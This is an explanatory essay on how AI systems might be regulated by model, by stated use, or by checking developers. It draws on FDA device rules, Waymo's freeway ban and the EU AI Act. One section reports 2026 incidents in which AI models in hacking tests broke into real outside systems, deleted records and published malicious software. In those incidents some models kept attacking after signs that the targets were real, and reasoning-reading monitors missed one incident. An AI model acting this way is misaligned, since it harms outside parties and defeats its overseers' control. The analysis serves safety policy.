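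Khlaaf grades severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor, with no long-term harm), and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). On the film site, an error that changes "not funny" to "funny" causes some people to waste an evening. This error happens every day but does little harm, so its grade is 4A.

In a hospital, the dropped "not" might come from "must not have penicillin". Suppose that 1 mistake in 20 concerns something this dangerous, that doctors notice nine out of ten of those, and that 1 in 50 of the rest kills or permanently disables a patient. At 10 mistakes a day, the expected number of deaths or permanent disabilities per day is 10 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/50, or one in a thousand. For a single hospital that is one about every three years, which an assessor might grade 1D, catastrophic but "remote". For a group of 100 hospitals it is one every ten days. The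 letter is therefore meaningful only once the assessors have decided whether to count the risk for one hospital or for the whole group.

The table shows what various changes would do to the group of 100 hospitals.

| Change | One death or disability every |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| The model makes half as many mistakes | 20 days |
| Ordinary software copies allergies and doses straight from the record, which removes 90% of the dangerous mistakes | 100 days |
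| Doctors come to trust the summaries and notice only half of the dangerous mistakes | 2 days |
| The model makes half as many mistakes, but doctors notice only half of the dangerous ones | 4 days |

The most effective improvement on this list doesn't change the model. A more accurate model could even make patients less safe if it led doctors to check less. A certificate giving the model's error rate as 1% would be true, but the hospitals would learn very little from it about their patients' safety.

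The hospitals would still need that 1% figure for their own kind of notes. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, unlike the random failures of worn parts. The mistakes might cluster in notes with long drug lists, where they are most dangerous, which would make the calculation above too optimistic. Every other number in it is invented too, and hospitals would struggle to supply real ones. Khlaaf acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of estimating how often AI systems fail, and she leaves it outside her framework. Her method is good at finding hazards and showing where to intervene, but it can't yet produce a failure estimate like aviation's one in a billion.

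### Misuse and missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a similar argument about deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. Apart from the link, the email may contain only a reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model is not shown, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

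They see the same pattern in biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, and in disinformation, where an attacker can ask for accurate summaries and add the misleading part later. A model without the context will help some attackers and refuse many honest users. They conclude that the main defences, such as email filters, should be where attacks arrive.

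Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on flawed medical or legal advice, though they set that subject aside. They would keep model testing too, and want outsiders to test what new things attackers can do with the best models, so that defenders are warned early. Developers have little reason to look hard, since they might find a danger they couldn't fix.

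Two years later, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they applied this thinking to plans for blocking releases. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore require ever wider controls, eventually including licences for releases and restrictions on published weights.

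Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. This would include AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. These measures work no matter which AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. They admit that this approach needs many agencies and a competent government, and that the American record so far is underwhelming.

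They also concede that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months could help a great deal if hospitals used them to fix their software, so a short delay and a resilience programme would complement each other. But they oppose a lasting power to decide which models may be released.

The phishing example is also somewhat dated. It describes a model that writes text for a user without information about how the text will be used. An agent that breaks into a computer carries out the harmful act itself and has a good deal of information about its surroundings. But it may still lack the kind of context Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, such as whether the owner has agreed to a security test.

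### Regulators who know their field

If the rules depend on the use, many of the regulators already exist. A transport authority has decades of accident reports, and a medical regulator knows how drug errors happen. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (US Department of Transportation, 2024) describes an approach that uses operational experience, lessons learned and simulation to find hazards before they threaten roads or airspace. A new agency for frontier models would have no comparable experience.

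A sector regulator can also apply one standard whatever the technology. A wrong dose is equally dangerous whether a nurse, a spreadsheet or a language model produced it, so the regulator doesn't need a legal definition of AI or a computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour checking the developer, but they report another argument for regulating uses, which is that it leaves developers free to experiment without needing licences or having to meet many technical standards.

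Standards tied to each use need not be light. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) want societies to decide democratically how much risk to accept from AI, citing the thresholds for nuclear systems as a precedent. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf wrote in *Nature* in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. In a hospital or a weapons system, her approach could be stricter than anything Anthropic has proposed. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with her that context matters, but they are much warier of government power and disagree with her about how much the state should do.

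Sector regulators have weaknesses of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that they can be less effective when their objectives conflict. For example, a transport department told to get self-driving lorries onto the roads may be less strict about their safety. Regulating by sector can also leave gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. Someone might ask the same chatbot about a rash, a tenancy agreement and a child's homework, and it isn't obvious which regulator should oversee it.

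### Where the declared use is a poor guide

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He accepts that many safeguards belong in the system or its surroundings, but thinks that some belong in the model and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. The case for putting safeguards in the model is clearest when the deployer's declared purpose makes no difference, such as when an attacker asks a homework helper about weapons.

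How much this matters depends on what else the attacker needs. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and authorities can intervene at each step. Hacking has fewer steps outside the computer, but they argue that automated tools have long found software flaws faster than people can, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. This is less reassuring for a small hospital that can't install updates quickly than for a large software company, and they expect under-defended systems like the hospital's to be at real risk.

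Standards tied to each use are hard to apply to models with published weights because nobody controls how they are deployed. There may be no company to apply for approval, keep records or switch the model off. But certifying the model has a similar problem when its developer is abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that most advanced models are developed by companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain would find it hard to make a Chinese developer seek a certificate, but it could forbid a British hospital from using the model without a safety case.

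Agents cause trouble because they move between settings. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, gives the example of a system that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". That system can't do much damage, however capable the model inside it, because the engineer has removed nearly everything that makes a general model useful. The invoice agent from the first section, by contrast, needs to read emails, open attachments and move money. Its stated use may be paying suppliers, but its real operating domain is everything its permissions allow it to reach.

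Finally, many deployers are small. A firm with twelve employees could test how well a model summarises its clients' notes, but it couldn't investigate whether the model behaves badly in rare situations. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* observes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Aviation divides such work sensibly between suppliers, who provide evidence about their components, and the aircraft manufacturer, which analyses what happens when those components fail in its aircraft. An AI developer could likewise provide checked facts about the model, while the small firm analysed the hazards of its own product. But somebody would have to check those facts, which is part of what advocates of model certification want.

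### Model and setting in the 2026 test incidents

Four incidents that came to light in 2026 allow an unusually direct comparison of the effects of a model and its setting. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes how its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The testers had deliberately left off the safeguards included in the public versions.

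| Model | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real |
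| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database |

Much of the blame for the incidents lies with the setting. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats them as failures of containment, for which the remedies are decades old. Khlaaf similarly told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face well before they reached its data. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It also found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it has studied closely. With those filters off, isolation was the main remaining barrier, and one mistake removed it, whereas airliners must be designed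 so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and suggested that the models believed everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. The researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm but carried on attacking, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

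They also tested several models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The setting was the same for all three, so the difference came from the models. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the exercise was a simulation, which was true this time.

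A separate incident also suggests that the configuration was not solely to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access for a test. Nearly all the analysis so far comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people divide the blame, though it has signed an agreement with the evaluation organisation METR for an independent investigation.

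The incidents raise problems for both sides. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. A certifier relying on those checks would probably have passed Mythos 5, which supports Khlaaf's view that general tests miss what happens in particular settings.

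But an operational design domain protects people only if the system's departure from it is detected. In these tests the written domain was a simulation with no internet, and Mythos 5 kept reasoning as though it were still inside. Outside monitoring can also fail if it relies on the model's own account. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

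In Anthropic's four cases, changing the setting would have protected outsiders more than changing the model. Working isolation would probably have protected them completely, whereas the newer models still misbehaved in almost a third of the simulated runs. But isolation failed in the OpenAI case, and whether a setting can contain a model depends partly on how good the model is at escaping.

European drone rules already base their containment requirements on both the drone's speed and the number of people nearby. For a model under test, hacking ability corresponds to the drone's speed, and testers can measure some of it in advance. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, reports that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI could have used such measurements to decide how strongly to isolate the model.

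## Approval by stated use in medicine, on roads and in EU law

Regulators of medical software and self-driving cars already tie approval to a stated use, reasoning that a hazard depends on its setting. The EU's AI Act extends this approach to AI products in general. In each case, someone states the intended use in advance, and an assessor, sometimes the maker, checks the product against it. The three sets of rules differ most in what happens when people use the product for something else.

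### Medical software in the United States

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. An app that measures how steadily somebody walks is a device if its maker sells it for detecting Parkinson's disease, but not if the maker sells it to hikers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by their intended use and the risk to patients.

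| Class | Example | Usual review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressor | None, though general rules on labelling and manufacturing apply |
| II (moderate risk) | Software that flags possible strokes on brain scans | 510(k) clearance |
| III (high risk) | Implanted pacemaker | Premarket approval |

For 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective. If no suitable device exists for comparison and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA then assesses the device on its own merits, and later applicants can compare their devices with that one. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and usually requires clinical trials.

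The stated use can be narrow. In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes not yet diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs from one model of camera. In a trial of 900 patients in primary care, the program found about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. Those figures are useful to a clinic because the patients, staff and camera in the trial matched the stated use.

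The FDA's list of AI devices grew from 1,451 entries to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share at 76%. None of the listed devices uses a large language model or other generative AI, so the FDA has not yet authorised anything like the triage tool from the first section.

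Few of these devices went through a trial like IDx-DR's. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed an earlier version of the list and found that 1,195 of 1,247 devices, or 96%, had come through 510(k) clearance. This clearance establishes that a device resembles an older one, which may itself have reached the market the same way. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance does not establish that a device is safe and effective.

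Researchers have found large gaps in the clinical evidence for authorised AI medical devices. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published validation on patient data for 226 of 521 authorised devices (43%), and randomised trials for only 22. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

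A recall may involve only a software correction, and recalls, like airworthiness directives, are partly a sign that the follow-up works. But so many early recalls suggest that the FDA's review missed faults that better testing might have caught. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, but neither had most of the others, so this alone doesn't show that trials would have prevented the recalls.

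### Approving future changes in advance

The maker of an AI device may want to retrain it every few months, but a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which would be slow and expensive at that pace. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects.

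Suppose a company sells a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might contain the following:

- **Description of modifications:** the company will retrain the program on images from new scanners.
- **Modification protocol:** the retrained program must find at least 95% of collapsed lungs in images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and must do no worse than before for women or for older patients.
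- **Impact assessment:** retraining for new scanners might make the program worse on old ones, so the company will test it on both.

The plan lets the company release the retrained program without asking the FDA again only if the program passes. A version that also flagged tumours would need a new submission, because that is a different intended use. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) explains that the FDA wants a plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that changes outside the authorised plan still need a new submission.

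A plan can cover a device that updates itself automatically. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version of the guidance, included such "continuous learning" in its scope. The FAA is starting with networks that no longer change after installation. The difference is understandable, since many of these medical programs advise a doctor who can disagree, whereas a network flying an aircraft might act too quickly for anyone to object.

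The 2024 guidance also requires a competitor that wants 510(k) clearance to compare its product with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a version that the FDA had never examined could become the benchmark for the next device.

### Context of use in drug decisions

The FDA takes a similar approach when a drug company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug. In January 2025 it published a draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, for judging whether a model's output is credible enough to use as evidence. The company first states the question it wants to answer and then the model's "context of use", its exact role in answering that question. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how much harm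 a wrong decision could do.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company testing a drug with a life-threatening side effect wants to use a model to predict which trial participants can safely go home after a dose and which should stay in hospital. The decision depends on the model alone, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but the factory also measures a sample of the vials independently. A wrongly filled vial could still hurt a patient, but the model has less influence on the decision to release it, so the risk is lower.

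The company then plans and carries out tests in proportion to the risk, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context. If the factory stopped measuring its sample, the same model would need stronger evidence.

### Two ways of approving a car

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without waiting for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to examine them. NHTSA buys some cars to test, investigates defects and can order recalls. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, much as the FAA approves an aircraft design. Countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals under shared regulations.

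Both systems developed for vehicles with human drivers. Their rules traditionally covered brakes, lights and crash protection, while governments assessed drivers' skill separately, through driving licences. A driverless car is both vehicle and driver, so someone has to judge how well its software drives.

Approval of driverless cars usually starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. These might be the streets of one city, in any weather except snow, at up to 45 miles per hour. In the United States, the states control much of what follows. A company applying to put driverless cars into service in California must describe this domain and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it.

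UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case for the domain in which the vehicle will operate. An independent assessor checks the developer's argument and evidence. The standard sets no driving test or maximum crash rate. It includes long lists of things that engineers might forget, so that the argument covers them.

UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep checking its claims once the vehicles are in service. For example, if the developer claims that its cars stay out of closed lanes, it could count how often they enter one. A rising count would reveal an error in the argument before anybody got hurt. But the developer writes most of the argument, so the argument's reliability depends heavily on how hard the assessor looks for omissions.

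Type approval is moving the same way. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to have a safety case and a safety management system, and to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Regulators have thus moved from fixed lists to structured arguments where the technology is hardest to specify.

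There are two versions of the rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so no authority can grant approvals under it before the very end of 2026. The other version is a global technical regulation, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes as a parallel text. It falls under a separate 1998 UN agreement that is compatible with self-certification and includes the United States, though members don't have to adopt every regulation made under it.

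### Waymo's freeways and its city streets

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, from using or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. The cars may still use ordinary streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the incidents behind the ban: three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV found that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt near the construction site and that its cars hit nothing there.

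The DMV made the change by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. These were the only areas outside California where it had offered freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

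Waymo's overall safety record is good, though the company compiled it itself. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The nearest thing to an outside check is a 2024 study that Waymo's staff wrote with the insurer Swiss Re. It covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury. Crashes are harder to leave out of this kind of study because people have filed claims for them.

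The record is compatible with the ban because the 82% figure is an average over every road the cars used. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, since Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only in November 2025. A car can be much safer than a human driver on those streets and still handle a freeway closure badly. (Fatal crashes are also so rare that even 270 million miles gives limited evidence about them.) A regulator that could only approve or reject the whole car would have had to either tolerate the problem with closures or take a service with few injury crashes off the streets.

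Still, the incidents reveal a weakness in written domains. The cars were driving where they were permitted to until construction crews closed part of a road. A permit's map can't show every temporary closure, so the car itself has to detect that conditions have changed and that it should stop or leave. Excluding construction zones from the domain would help only if the software could recognise them.

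### What the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and it recognises two kinds. One is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, if the AI is the product itself or a safety component and the product requires an outside assessment. The other is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers:

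- biometrics, such as recognising faces in a crowd
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and emergency care
- policing
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The classification depends on the "intended purpose" stated by the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the specific context and conditions of use, so it resembles an operational design domain. It also covers the provider's advertising as well as its technical documents, so a company can't sell a product for one purpose and document it for another.

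*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would therefore fall outside the definition, while software that decides when the doors may open would still be covered. A system on the Annex III list can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task. The provider must document why and register the system.

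Most high-risk systems on the list need no outside assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in every area except biometrics check their own systems against the Act's requirements. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for instance, would examine its own quality management and technical documents and declare that the system complies. The legislators explained that they limited outside assessment because certifiers so far had experience mainly with product safety. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

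For biometrics, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which is an outside organisation, usually a private company, designated by a government to do these assessments. Some notified bodies have failed badly in other industries. AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure. The table applies the rules to the products from the first section and two others.

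| Product | Probably high-risk? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool for an emergency department | Yes, as a medical device and as a listed use | A notified body, under medical device law |
| Homework helper that explains sums | No | Nobody |
| Program that marks pupils' exams | Yes, as a listed use | The provider |
| Agent that pays invoices | No | Nobody |
| Cameras that pick out faces in a crowd | Yes, as a listed use | The provider if it follows the standards in full, otherwise a notified body |

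The first four could all use the same language model. The invoice agent could lose a company a great deal of money, but the Act concentrates on health, safety and fundamental rights, so that risk falls mostly to the company and its insurers.

### Late standards and later dates

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and somebody has to decide what that means for a program that marks exams. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the details. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. The standards work roughly like the means of compliance that the FAA accepts for aircraft.

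The Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025, but the work ran late, and so did the appointment of national authorities. The EU gave both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
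| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules only once the standards were ready. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, which will apply whether or not the standards exist, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Without the standards, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body unless the Commission issued substitute specifications, and some manufacturers of regulated products could no longer assess themselves. But the company that ranks job applicants could still assess itself, and with no agreed method it would have more freedom to decide what counted as passing.

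A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can also go on selling the same model without meeting the new rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2030. The grace period spares companies from reassessing old products, but gives them a reason to put off improvements. An exam-marking program from November 2027 could stay on the market unchanged for years, while a much better version would have to comply in full.

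### Models and aircraft under the AI Act

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which apply whatever anyone builds on the models. All providers must document their models and give information to the companies that use them in products, though the Act relaxes some of these requirements for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra obligations, which include model evaluations, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the same computing threshold that Anthropic later proposed in the United States.

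The EU thus regulates both the model and its uses, but neither set of rules works like a type certificate for the model. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. It can follow a code of practice to show that it meets its duties, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of compliance. The developer's compliance also doesn't make products built on the model compliant, so the maker of the triage tool would still need its own assessment. The Act requires the maker's suppliers to provide the necessary information and technical access under a written agreement.

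The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to AI in aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, under the amendment reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*. EASA and the national aviation authorities keep their existing procedures. EASA's November 2025 proposal is part of this process. Cars are treated similarly, so a European robotaxi would go through vehicle approval rather than a separate assessment under the AI Act.

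The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group after concerns about overlapping rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. Even a general AI law therefore leaves the regulation of several industries to specialists, with considerable freedom in aviation. "Taking into account" a requirement is weaker than having to meet it, but it lets EASA adapt a rule on human oversight, for example, to a cockpit where the pilot has two seconds to react.

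### Use outside the stated purpose

A nurse in an emergency department might paste patients' symptoms into a general chatbot and ask who should be seen first. The chatbot's maker never offered it for triage, and no regulator has assessed it for that use.

In the United States, the FDA would probably have no device to regulate. Intended use depends on the maker's intentions, as shown by its claims, the product's design and the circumstances of sale. A product doesn't gain a new intended use just because its maker knows that doctors and nurses use it in another way. Doctors may also use an authorised device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, because the agency doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. That freedom can help patients whose condition is too rare for any maker to seek authorisation. But it leaves hospital policy and the threat of a malpractice suit as the main restraints on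 the nurse, and it rewards companies for being vague about what their products are for.

EU law puts more of the responsibility on whoever changes the purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the hospital adopted the chatbot for triage, it could become legally responsible for a high-risk system and need an assessment that it had no means of passing. The chatbot's maker would have to help with information and access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as most makers can be expected to do.

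It is less clear what would happen if one nurse did this without telling anybody, because someone would have to decide whether the hospital had changed the purpose or an employee had broken the rules. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern. If a maker sells a chatbot for "any task", no use is obviously outside its intended purpose.

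A Waymo passenger has no such opportunity, because the car won't take a road that Waymo has excluded. Waymo can enforce this because it owns the cars and controls their software. Enforcing such limits is harder with cars that people own. In 2016, a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot on a road it was not designed for when the car was in a fatal crash. US accident investigators later recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla maintained that an attentive driver could decide where to use Autopilot.

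| | Who states the use | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The maker, subject to FDA review | Clinicians may go ahead, but the maker may not promote the new use |
| Driverless taxis in California | The operator, in its permit | The car should refuse, and the state can narrow the permit |
| EU high-risk systems | The provider | Whoever makes a system high-risk takes on the provider's duties |

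The Californian approach protects people best when it works, since it doesn't depend on users knowing the rules. But a car can locate itself using satellites and a map, and it still missed the construction closures. A chatbot can only use the conversation to tell how it is being used. One trained to refuse every request to rank patients by urgency would turn away the nurse, and also a nursing student working through a textbook exercise.

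## The case for checking developers, and the institutions proposed

Nobody can predict everything people will do with a chatbot, which is one reason to check the company that makes it instead. Under the third position, outsiders examine how a developer searches for dangers, what it does about those it finds, and who in the company can stop a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach for frontier AI, and most of the American plans published in 2026 include some form of it.

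### Judging a method without a pass mark

Nobody yet knows which test score would show that a frontier model is safe enough, which is why Anthropic's framework leaves the decisive word "significant" undefined. But an examiner can recognise a bad testing method without knowing what the pass mark should be. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons. An examiner finds that the testers had two days, that they tested an earlier version than the one released, and that the manager who approved the results earns a bonus if the model ships on time. The examiner can tell from these findings that the developer doesn't know how dangerous the model is, even though the examiner doesn't know either.

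Checks on the company also cover the months before release, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems. An examiner who asked how Anthropic confirmed that its test systems were isolated might have found the unintended internet connection without knowing anything about the models, though the right question is easy to think of afterwards.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that detailed technical criteria would become outdated. A threshold that suits today's models will be wrong for later ones, and the model might stop being the right thing to regulate if most of the danger comes from how others customise it. A law that requires a company's method to be adequate could still work after both changes.

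King distinguishes two checks on developers. A compliance check establishes whether a developer kept the promises in its own published safety framework, and an adequacy check establishes whether those promises were good enough. A developer whose framework promised only to "consider" the risks would easily pass a compliance check. King compares the two checks to a teacher glancing at an essay to see that it answers the question, and then working out whether its argument is sound.

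The adequacy check therefore matters most, but it brings back part of the original problem. An examiner can tell that two days of testing is too little but may not be able to tell whether two months is enough. This makes the method better at catching careless developers than at confirming that a developer has done enough. Aviation regulators accept a similar limit with DO-178C, but decades of safe flying support that standard, and even the FAA doesn't want to rely on process alone for machine learning. The evidence about a developer would still have to include tests of its models.

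### Safety cases, from Piper Alpha to the Nimrod

Engineers already use a document called a safety case for this kind of judgment. Its author, normally the company responsible for the hazard, states a claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The best-known example comes from Britain, which adopted safety cases for offshore oil after the industry's deadliest accident.

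A government inspector visited the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in June 1988. On 6 July, the day shift removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not gas-tight. The night crew didn't know this because the permit for the valve work was not with the permit for the pump. When they restarted the pump that evening, gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

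Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that these inspections were too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. He wanted fewer rules about particular equipment and more about the goals it had to achieve. Under regulations made in 1992, the operator of each offshore installation must show in a safety case that it has identified everything that could cause a major accident, has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and has a management system that will keep them that low. The installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted the safety case. No accident on that scale has happened in British waters since, though safety cases can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the industry also changed its equipment and procedures.

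For an AI model, the main claim might be that offering it from the company's own servers will not help anyone carry out a biological attack. The developer could try to show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that filters keep people from getting at it. If it relied on filters, it would need evidence for several smaller claims:

- The filters catch nearly all dangerous requests.
- Skilled people who tried to get round the filters failed.
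- Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filters.
- Staff would notice a new way round the filters before it spread.

A reviewer who couldn't estimate the chance of an attack could still notice that no evidence supported the third claim. The reviewer could also see that the whole argument depended on that claim, because a thief with the weights would never encounter the filters.

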